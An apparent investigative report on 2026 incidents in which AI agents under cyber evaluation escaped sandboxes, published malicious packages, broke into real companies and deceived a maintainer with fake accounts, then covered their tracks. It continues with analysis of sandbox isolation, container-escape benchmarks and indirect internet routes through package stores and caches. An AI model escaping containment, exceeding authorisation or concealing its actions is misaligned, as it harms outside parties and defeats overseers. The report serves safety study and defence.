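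They also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They therefore could not, for example, restart a recorded run with one condition changed, as Anthropic later did to study its own incidents.

The transcripts available on the investigators' second visit covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, which the investigators estimate covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. They revised their report substantially each time, so the single two-day visit OpenAI first planned would have produced a much poorer account.

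Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the studied agents' point of view. When a studied agent gave a malicious code change a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them.

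The number of messages and the order of the main events come from stored files, and OpenAI's technical timeline supports much of the sequence. Claims about why agents acted, or how rarely they tried to deceive people, depend more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement.

Critics questioned whether the investigation was independent. OpenAI chose the dates, controlled access to the data and could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and withheld some figures to protect its intellectual property. It could also choose not to invite the same investigators again, which might make them reluctant to offend it.

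The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They state in the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Even so, they say they "stand by" their "substantive claims and conclusions".

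This is a reasonable defence of the report's contents, since the investigators disclosed the pressures on them and several of their findings embarrass OpenAI. The objection that OpenAI decided which questions they could ask remains unanswered. Nobody outside the company has published a comparable study of why staff let the run continue on June 27, or why they restarted the evaluations on July 7.

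According to the privacy association IAPP, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, with answers due by October 1. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on the incident to the Senate on September 30. Common Dreams quotes two experts from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena, who argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such incidents. As a permanent solution, they call for a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony.

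## Did the other incidents of 2026 come from the sandbox or from the model?

OpenAI's agents had to get past several barriers to reach Hugging Face. In the other well-documented incidents of 2026, the agents, mostly Claude models, used an internet connection that Anthropic had left open by mistake or AISI had left open on purpose. The testers made these attacks possible, but the models still carried them out. The testers have disagreed, sometimes with their own earlier statements, about whether the failure of the sandbox or of the model matters more.

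| Case | Internet access | Instructions about the internet | Did the agent recognise real systems? | How the attack ended | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Unintended | "No access" | Yes, but it assumed they were part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the target stopped responding | Anthropic, in July |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Unintended | "No access" | It considered the idea and dismissed it | The session timed out | Anthropic, in July |
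| Internal research model, one run | Unintended | "No access" | Yes, late in the run | The model stopped | Anthropic, in July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, one run | Unintended | "No access" | It briefly considered the idea | The model used up its text budget | Anthropic, in August |
| UK case, ten runs | Intended | Access, without limits on its use | Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated | AISI stopped the evaluation | AISI's security team, in July |

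### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR discovered a fourth incident, which dated from January.

Irregular, an outside evaluation company, built all the exercises. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompts also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

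Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the intended target without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, broke into its web application, downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. In its reasoning, it described the site and its users as real. Three other runs attacked the same company.

Mythos 5 tried to reach its target through PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Documents in the exercise referred to a package that did not exist there, so the model published a malicious one under that name. To open an account, it tried many email providers, searched for a phone number and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then dismissed the concern, partly because it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that the environment was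 staged. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to enter the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

The internal research model lost its target halfway through the task because the target machine was set to run for only 24 hours. The model looked for the machine elsewhere, tested whether the internet was real, and decided that the internet was a sealed replica. It then broke into a neighbouring company's system, which it mistook for another contestant's target. It stopped when it later recognised that the company was real.

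The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It identified the task as impossible and tried to quit, but the command failed because the harness was misconfigured. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outside organisation's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's private information.

Only the research model ended its attack on its own. Limits on time and text stopped two of the other models. The research model's incident happened partly because its target could run for only 24 hours, so an evaluator who limits the target's running time should end the agent's run when that time is up.

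Nobody noticed these attacks as they happened. The earliest of the first three dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by July 30, and neither had detected the activity.

### The UK case

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. AISI kept the agents in virtual machines but gave them internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cybersecurity work. According to Out-Law, one possible cause listed in AISI's technical report is that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

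Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Most were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5 to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used accounts in the names of several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

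The agents never tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI's security team noticed the attack because one agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation while it ran.

All seven models had internet access, but their records differed:

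| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap between Mythos 5 and the five other models if the runs had been independent, but one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One unusual run may therefore have led to others. AISI had also given some agents a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible within its rules. If Mythos 5 received that prompt more often than the other models, the comparison would be unfair to it.

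AISI's overall rate was almost 2,000 times Anthropic's. Most of that gap is probably because the two organisations counted different kinds of runs. AISI counted runs of one difficult evaluation in which every agent had internet access, whereas Anthropic counted any run in which Claude might have been able to get access.

### OpenAI's later disclosures and the reported tens of thousands

OpenAI disclosed two more cases on August 4, the day AISI published its report. Both involved models that had gone beyond the bounds of their tests, and one had broken into a real website, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026).

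The following month, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The sources counted any episode in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing a safeguard, setting up a message board, leaving a sandbox, hijacking a website or trying to avoid a monitor. The count included failed attempts and some incidents from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm.

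Even a low rate can produce such a total over enough runs. Mills notes that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs on tasks that it could not solve any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. The total also combines internal testing with real-world use, so it can't be turned into a rate for evaluations.

The same sources compared the severity of these episodes to that of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September, which included the breach of an Australian government website and the posting of 53 ChatGPT users' images online. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

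### Evidence for a configuration failure

In July, Anthropic called its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic had instructed the models to attack a system and told them, wrongly, that they could not reach the real internet. Realistic details are common in cybersecurity exercises, so an agent can't conclude from a convincing target alone that it has left the exercise. If the internet connection had been closed, as intended, no outsider would have been harmed.

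Anthropic's later experiments, the replays described earlier, provide further support because all three models changed their behavior when given clear enough information. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 always abandoned its original route to publishing the package after reading that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Opus 4.7 left the real company alone once an operator's note prohibited access. The research model stopped every time its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real.

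The models also behaved better when they could quit. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that allowed it to end a broken task without penalty. Every time, the model ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A working way to quit might well have prevented the Opus 4.6 incident too, given how often that model tried to quit.

### Evidence that the models failed as well

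Mythos 5 mostly didn't change its mind when the evidence changed, which suggests that it didn't simply believe a false prompt. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read only about 1% of them that way. The model could recognise the evidence, but the course it had already taken affected how it interpreted that evidence.

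Doubt about whether the target was real did not make the model much more careful either. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, it wrote that the target might be real about 11% of the time. Stronger signs of a real internet raised that share to 88%, but the model acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without them.

Instructions also became less effective as the model kept working. A reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. A rule in the opening prompt may therefore be less effective in a run of many hours than a short test suggests.

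Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It usually acknowledged that the company was real, so extra proof of that made no difference. What mattered was permission:

| Evidence added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of them only reading data |
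| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 raised ownership or authorisation without prompting in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company, the model acknowledged every time that it had no permission. The false statement about internet access does not explain this failure well, because the model had already worked out that it was on a real website.

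The research model's decision to stop in the original run was at least partly luck. It had looked encouraging in July because the model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further stretch of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would take about 120 actions to reach an even chance of stopping, but it might never stop if it tended to repeat its earlier decision to continue.

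Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 internally represented its environment as real, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the translation indicated that the environment was real, but the model's written reasoning showed no matching doubt. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Even without this result, the other experiments support the claim that the model's reasoning was biased, but they don't show that it was lying.

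### What the UK case adds

In AISI's test, the agents had internet access with their operator's permission, and Mythos 5 still attacked people outside the exercise. Accidental internet access, one of the main excuses for such incidents, therefore doesn't explain this one.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI studied why in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They built simulated copies of the evaluation, watched what models did in them, and asked the models about the scope of the task. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less prominent behaviour.

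That is hard to explain as an honest mistake about the environment. A model may reason differently when asked a direct question than when working on a task, so the answer may not show what it believed during the attack. But that difference would still be a serious fault in an agent that works for hours without anyone asking it questions.

AISI's faulty prompt led some agents to believe they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it as intended, so the prompt can't explain all of the misbehavior.

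### Why both explanations can hold in one run

Failures in both the sandbox and the model contributed to the Opus 4.6 incident. The harness should have let the model quit, and the network should have contained it. The model never questioned whether it had permission to enter the machines it found. In only 1% of its reasoning steps, it raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated party, and then it carried on. Fixing the harness, fixing the network or using a more careful model would each probably have prevented the attack.

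Anthropic tested something close to this by giving Mythos 5 and other models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point just before the decision to publish the package. Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of replays, whereas Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined every time. The open connection was the same for all of them. However, the replays covered only one turn, and a model may reject another model's plan more readily than its own.

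Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems. The September assessment kept both explanations but put more weight on the models' behaviour than the July report had.

Whether people attribute the incidents to the sandbox or to the model affects what they fix. AISI (2026) argues that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. That is the right standard for a sandbox, but it doesn't protect the many users whose work requires giving agents internet access.

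Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but its own tests give some reason for caution. In simulated software and data engineering tasks that an agent could not finish from inside its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Impossible tasks are presumably less common in ordinary work, but two of the models tried to leave the sandbox even though these were not hacking exercises.

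### What training contributed

If the model is partly at fault, training is the obvious place to look for a cause, and Anthropic had already seen signs of trouble there. In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, it noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. In April, it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems that included loopholes and broken set-ups.

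To test whether such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks that models could cheat on. It then placed this version and eight of its production models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. That version attacked in 38% of runs, and the production models never did. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce a model willing to carry out a long attack, but not that cheating caused the incidents with Mythos 5, which did not attack in the simulation.

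Another experiment bears more directly on Mythos 5. Anthropic had prepared training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle stops it. It left them out of the final model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and employees preferred the version without them. Later, it resumed training from a copy of Mythos 5 saved partway through, with a larger set of these tasks. A grading model then rated biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 as the worst.

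| Version of Mythos 5 | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Halfway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 |
| Final model | 4.1 |
| Trained further with more tasks that reward stopping | 2.8 |

The last two versions share the same starting point, so comparing them gives better evidence than comparing separately trained models. However, the comparison used only 12 simulated scenarios, and a lower score for biased reasoning does not necessarily mean fewer attacks. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake, but it still has not found a single root cause.

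### Who has checked these accounts?

AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the UK case on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine Mythos 5 runs. Both organisations have a stake in the findings, since AISI designed the test and Anthropic built the model. This makes Anthropic's criticism of its own model and AISI's list of its own errors more persuasive.

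According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because of awareness of being tested. If it was awareness, the improvement may not carry over to real work.

METR has a better claim to independence. It had called for outside researchers to investigate serious incidents, or at least review the companies' findings, according to The Decoder's coverage of the Hugging Face attack. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement that lets METR study all four of the company's incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. This is broader access than OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend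 it. AISI has also said it intends to review the UK case with METR.

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but the review can't serve as an independent check on what happened in the incidents.

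METR (2026) also reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. This fits the view that isolation prevents such attacks, since METR's sandboxes start without internet access. But an initial scan can miss cases, as Anthropic's did.

### What a controlled comparison would need

The incidents don't show how much of the behaviour came from the model, because the models, tasks and prompts all differed. Anthropic's closest attempt at a fair comparison was a simulated capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

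Even there, the models did not face identical conditions. An AI auditor ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and its choices could differ between runs. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they said they believed that the environment, or at least the people in it, were fake. They were right, so the results are hard to apply to the real internet.

A better experiment would start every model from the beginning of the same task and assign the suspected causes at random. Some runs would use a solvable version of the task and others an impossible one. Some prompts would describe the internet access correctly and others wrongly, and the scope rules and the option to quit would also vary. Agents would have no shared place to leave notes, so each run would be independent evidence. If models behaved alike under the same conditions, and badly only when the set-up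 was faulty, that would support the configuration explanation. Large differences between models in a sound set-up would suggest that the models were the cause.

The number of runs needed depends on how common the behaviour is. If two models' true rates were 21% and 3%, about 50 runs of each would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's July review found a rate of one run in 23,500, and to detect a doubling of that rate, researchers would need about 550,000 runs under each condition. In practice, they have to use difficult or impossible tasks that provoke the behaviour more often, so their results will overstate how often it occurs in ordinary evaluations.

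Making the test realistic is the harder problem. Researchers can't let agents attack strangers' computers to test whether they would, but an agent in a simulation may behave badly because it correctly recognises that it is in one. A partial solution would be to use real machines, with their owners' consent, and isolate them from all other systems. An agent that assumed these machines were simulated would then be wrong, and researchers could measure how often it attacked them.

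## How much isolation does an agent evaluation need?

An agent that can write and run its own attacks needs to run in at least a virtual machine, on a network that blocks outgoing traffic by default. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice about containers in general. As Marchand and colleagues summarise it, a hypervisor is the minimum, and a container inside it should run without any privileges the program doesn't need.

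Neither measure is enough without the other. In July 2026, AISI's agents never tried to break out of their virtual machines, but they attacked people over an internet connection AISI had given them. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection and got out through the package store.

### From containers to separate machines

| Layer | What runs still share | What a failure exposes | Main cost |
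|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel and hardware | The host and all its other containers | Careful configuration |
| Container with a user-space kernel | The hardware and limited access to the host's kernel | The same, but only after a second break-in | Slow file handling |
| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor and hardware | That machine, or the whole host if the hypervisor fails | Fixed memory, some incompatible software |
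| Separate machine and account | The network and the operator's management systems | That machine and whatever its credentials open | Idle hardware, more administration |

Ordinary containers barely slow a program down, but how well they isolate it depends on how the operator sets them up. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a hardened configuration that removes administrator powers, makes the container's system files read-only, disconnects the network and limits memory and processes. A program that exploits a flaw in the shared kernel can still bypass all of these settings.

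gVisor's substitute kernel runs as an ordinary program between the container and the host, so an attack written for the Linux kernel meets different software. An agent would have to break gVisor first, and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. According to Anthropic's guide, pure calculation runs at full speed under gVisor, simple requests to the kernel take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Coding tasks probably suffer more than mathematical ones, because installing packages and running tests both involve many files. gVisor doesn't remove every shared limit either, as the exhaustion tests at Google showed.

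A small virtual machine, or microVM, has very little simulated hardware. Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, can start one in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory, so speed is no longer a strong argument against virtual machines. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives every coding agent a microVM with its own Linux kernel. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor, because their security depends on the hypervisor and its simulated devices.

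Compatibility is a bigger problem than speed. METR offers two kinds of microVM on its platform and lists problems with each. Programs built for 32-bit processors don't run by default. In one kind, web browsers fail unless the task switches off their built-in sandbox. In the other, the host counts its cache of the virtual machine's disk towards the virtual machine's memory limit, so a burst of disk activity can make the host's kernel kill the whole virtual machine and end the run.

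None of METR's stronger isolation layers can give a sandbox access to a graphics processor. If an AI research task needs one, the operator has to grant an exception, and that part of the sandbox then runs as an ordinary container even at METR's strict level. METR suggests compensating by cutting off internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval of actions, or using dedicated machines. This weaker isolation is a concern because o3 reward-hacked far more often on METR's AI research tasks than on its general software tasks.

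Separate machines protect other runs from a failed hypervisor and from exhausted memory, but only if the accounts are separate too. On July 19, OpenAI's agents went from controlling the package store to administering a cluster in the company's cloud. According to OpenAI, they obtained keys there to the systems that store secrets and manage cloud identities, and used them to create public entry points that may have exposed part of its internal research system to internet traffic. Dedicated hardware would have made little difference if it had held the same keys.

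### How often agents escape from containers

In March 2026, Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, released their container escape experiment as a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench. Four of its 18 scenarios involve software that manages containers across many machines. Eight involve the software that runs containers on a single machine, including cases where it is carelessly configured, and six involve the kernel.

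The researchers ran a known solution for every scenario to confirm that it worked. An expert rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, and two other experts gave similar ratings. Each attempt had a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

| Model | Successful runs | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40–60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39–59% |
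| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19–37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11–27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9–24% |

Large models usually succeeded at the two easiest levels, which a professional would finish in under half an hour. These scenarios mostly involve configuration mistakes that also occur in real software. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3, and no model succeeded at levels 4 or 5. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to repeat them.

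GPT-5.2's low score may reflect reluctance rather than a lack of skill. The model used language resembling a refusal in about 46% of its runs and gave up early in 92% of its failures, though Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training weakened the model. Evaluators can't rely on that reluctance, because GPT-5.2 sometimes objected and then completed the task anyway.

Keeping the configuration secret offers uncertain protection. Telling Opus 4.5 which weakness was present roughly doubled its success rate on hard tasks, but the same hint made little difference to GPT-5 except early in a run. Security specialists built the sandbox specifically to study escapes, but models still found four escape routes that the designers had not intended, including default login details in the virtual machine around the container.

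The benchmark covers only documented kinds of weakness, each with a known solution. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* explains that the institute limited the public version for security reasons and kept a private set of tests. The researchers also excluded attacks on the hypervisor and attempts to persuade human operators. The scores therefore don't measure whether an agent can exploit previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI's agents exploited several of those in July. The scores are also a poor guide to how often an agent would escape from a well-maintained container, because the researchers added the weaknesses deliberately.

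### Newer models and broken sandboxes

Within two months of the March results, Marchand and colleagues had tested further models with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview had solved every scenario at least once. The paper gives 56% as the comparable figure for Opus 4.5. That matches ten of the 18 scenarios, so it is probably the share that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, while 49% is its share of successful runs. The fortyfold increase in the token limit may account for part of the improvement.

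| Model | Failed runs | Failures in which the sandbox stopped responding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

Assuming each model again made five attempts at every scenario, or 90 in all, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 84% of them and the other three models in about two thirds. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox stopped responding, typically because an attack had crashed the container or the virtual machine around it. These failures are weak evidence of how well the containers would have held if they had kept running. In a real deployment, though, a crash would stop the agent and probably alert someone.

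These results predate the models of late 2026, which are likely to be better at escaping. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests. Mythos Preview already solved all of the public version of SandboxEscapeBench, so that version can no longer show much difference between such models. To learn whether their own sandbox holds, evaluators will need harder tests or will have to let the model attack a copy of it.

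### How a blocked sandbox can still reach the internet

A firewall that blocks direct internet access usually still lets a sandbox contact approved internal services. Suppose one of these is a package store that downloads missing packages from the internet. When the agent requests a missing package, the store makes the outside connection. The firewall permits both the sandbox's connection to the store and the store's connection to the internet. If a flaw lets the agent choose what the store downloads, the agent can use the store to reach the rest of the internet.

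A shared store can also carry an attack from one run to another. One of OpenAI's agents got the store to save an altered container image under a trusted name. Any run that later fetched the image would have executed the agent's code. OpenAI found no sign that any run did. Isolating each run in its own container would not have prevented this, because the harness itself would have fetched the image.

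OpenAI had a second indirect route, a web cache that gave some research runs controlled access to internet content. On May 26, agents used the cache and login tokens they had found online to set up a relay program on Hugging Face. If an approved site lets its users run programs, agents can therefore use it to reach sites that aren't approved.

METR advises evaluators to treat web search that runs on a model provider's servers as network access too, and to leave it off in high-risk evaluations. Its platform can reject requests for such tools even if the task's own settings allow them.

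### Closing the indirect routes

Giving each run its own package store, with a login that works only for that run, prevents agents in different runs from communicating through a shared store. It also lets an operator tell from the records which run made a request and cancel that run's access without disturbing the others. OpenAI had listed poor attribution of network activity among the risks its controls were meant to address, but a login shared by thousands of agents makes attribution difficult.

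Running thousands of stores may be impractical. A fixed, read-only copy of the permitted packages takes fewer resources, and many runs can safely share it as long as none can change it. To be properly read-only, the copy must not save anything in response to a request or fetch anything from outside. Removing an agent's permission to upload files is not enough. After OpenAI rebuilt its store, agents left messages in folder names.

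METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a way to give limited internet access to tasks that need particular websites. If the evaluator approves some sites, the harness starts a separate proxy for each run, outside the sandbox, that forwards requests only to those sites. By default, the proxy allows almost only read requests, so an agent can copy a project from GitHub but can't upload changes to it. The proxy also blocks connections to private addresses, so an agent can't use it to reach METR's internal systems.

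These restrictions don't stop every leak, because even a read request can carry information out in the address it asks for. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic also relies on the site name the program supplies, and according to Anthropic's guide, a program can sometimes disguise where it is connecting. The remedy is a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but every sandbox then needs the proxy's security certificate installed.

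Credentials should stay outside the sandbox too. On METR's platform, the harness makes all calls to the model, and the sandbox contains neither the key nor the address of the model service. If an agent needs a service that requires a login, the proxy can add the credential after the request leaves the sandbox. The agent then can't copy the key, but it can still misuse the access the key provides.

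Two network controls are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each control is faulty in 1 in 100 set-ups. If the faults are independent, both controls are faulty in 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of each control's faults come from a common cause, such as a settings file that both read, both are faulty in about 1 in 1,000. For high-risk runs, OpenAI now has one control at the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster. It is also adding restrictions to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundaries.

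Before a run, the evaluator should test every outgoing path from inside the sandbox, including direct connections, the package store, the name lookup service, the provider's web search, other runs' sandboxes, and the internal addresses where cloud machines get their credentials. Trying to open even one outside web page would probably have exposed the mistake behind Anthropic's incidents before any agent ran.

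If METR's harness can't apply one of the controls in its strict setting, it does not start, instead of running the task in a weaker sandbox. But the strict setting is not the default unless an operator makes it so, and in the standard setting the sandbox is usually an ordinary container.

### The UK institute's toolkit

AISI's August 2025 toolkit lets evaluators choose how strong a sandbox to use for each evaluation. It has one plug-in for groups of containers on a single machine, another for larger sets of containers under Kubernetes, and a third for virtual machines, which AISI recommends for high-risk work. CAISI, METR and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research have adopted parts of it with AISI's help.

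AISI's guidelines cover restrictions on tools, host access and the network. The institute intends senior staff responsible for the risk to decide on these restrictions with technical leads, case by case.

Considering the three areas separately helps because a strong choice in one does not make up for a weak choice in another. An evaluator who asked only whether the sandbox in the July test was "secure" could have missed its open network.

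The guidelines also become outdated quickly. In 2025, AISI worried mainly that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, and it was still researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes deliberately. It admits that it once considered open internet access an acceptable risk and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved.

### What each organisation had changed by the end of August

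| Organisation and date | In place | Planned or under way |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, August 4 | Detailed network controls in all evaluations except cyber ranges | The same controls for cyber ranges, live monitoring, more checks that tasks are solvable |
| OpenAI, August 26 | Virtual machines for high-risk runs, two layers of network control, no direct or indirect internet access for those runs, old package store removed | Narrower network access across research clusters, replacement or isolation of other shared services, continuous automated attack tests, a company-wide way to stop evaluations |
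| Anthropic, August 31 | High-risk internal cyber sandboxes moved to stronger isolation, outgoing traffic from its clusters blocked by default, rules for outside evaluators | Repairs to misconfigured sandboxes, further attempts to break its virtual machines, controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections |

OpenAI lists both finished and unfinished work under the heading "Changes made", which makes its progress look more complete than it was. It took the most drastic steps in July, when it required microVMs for every run in the affected research system and at first blocked all outgoing traffic. To meet specific needs, the later design lets high-risk runs use a cached copy of internet content and lets other research runs get live access through the same service if staff approve it case by case.

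Most of Anthropic's wider security work began before the incidents. In April it started a company-wide effort that included blocking outgoing connections from its clusters and retiring shared internal services. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies. Blocking connections from Anthropic's own clusters couldn't contain an agent running on Irregular's machines.

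Anthropic has therefore asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's own service, and the evaluator must verify this before every evaluation. The model being tested should first examine the sandbox's settings for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. If it gets out, it should stop and report how.

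Having a model try to escape its sandbox is a better test than a checklist of known paths, since the model may find a flaw nobody thought to check. But the test needs a secure outer sandbox, and a model that fails to escape in a short trial might still succeed over thousands of longer runs, so Anthropic recommends testing at length. Anthropic resumed outside cyber evaluations with the rules in place and says it follows them internally.

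### Why evaluators give up some containment

A closed sandbox can make an agent look less capable than it is. Human attackers download tools, read documentation and look up known flaws, so AISI gave its agents internet access to measure what they could do under similar conditions. It also switched off the developers' filters, because otherwise a low score might mean only that a filter had stopped the model.

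Both choices remove a protection just when the task calls for hacking. OpenAI reports that AISI's prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't say how the agents could use the internet. Anthropic also points out that cyber evaluations reward persistence and run many thousands of times, so even rare misbehaviour is likely to appear eventually.

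Isolation can also change the agent's behaviour by revealing that it is in a test. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which AISI told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find out as much as it could about where it was running and why. The agent identified AISI and one employee by name from inside the sandbox. A single request to an internal service returned the names of more than a thousand customised models, which the agent used to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research.

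The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. It also concluded that it was probably inside an evaluation, which could lead an agent to behave better than usual or deliberately underperform. AISI warns that removing every identifying detail may not help, because an unusually empty environment is itself a sign of a test. The researchers had told the agent to investigate its surroundings, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents do this without being asked.

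Some controls distort the task more directly. In one of METR's microVM set-ups, the proxy accepts each connection before reaching the outside machine, so every network port looks open to an agent that checks. That would mislead an agent in a hacking exercise, and METR advises using a different set-up for tasks that need accurate network behaviour. Another set-up records each program before letting it start. On half a processor core, a script that started programs one after another ran about 35 a second, compared with about 410 without the recording. This slowdown alone could make a task with many short commands run out of time.

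### Recorded pages and short lists of sites

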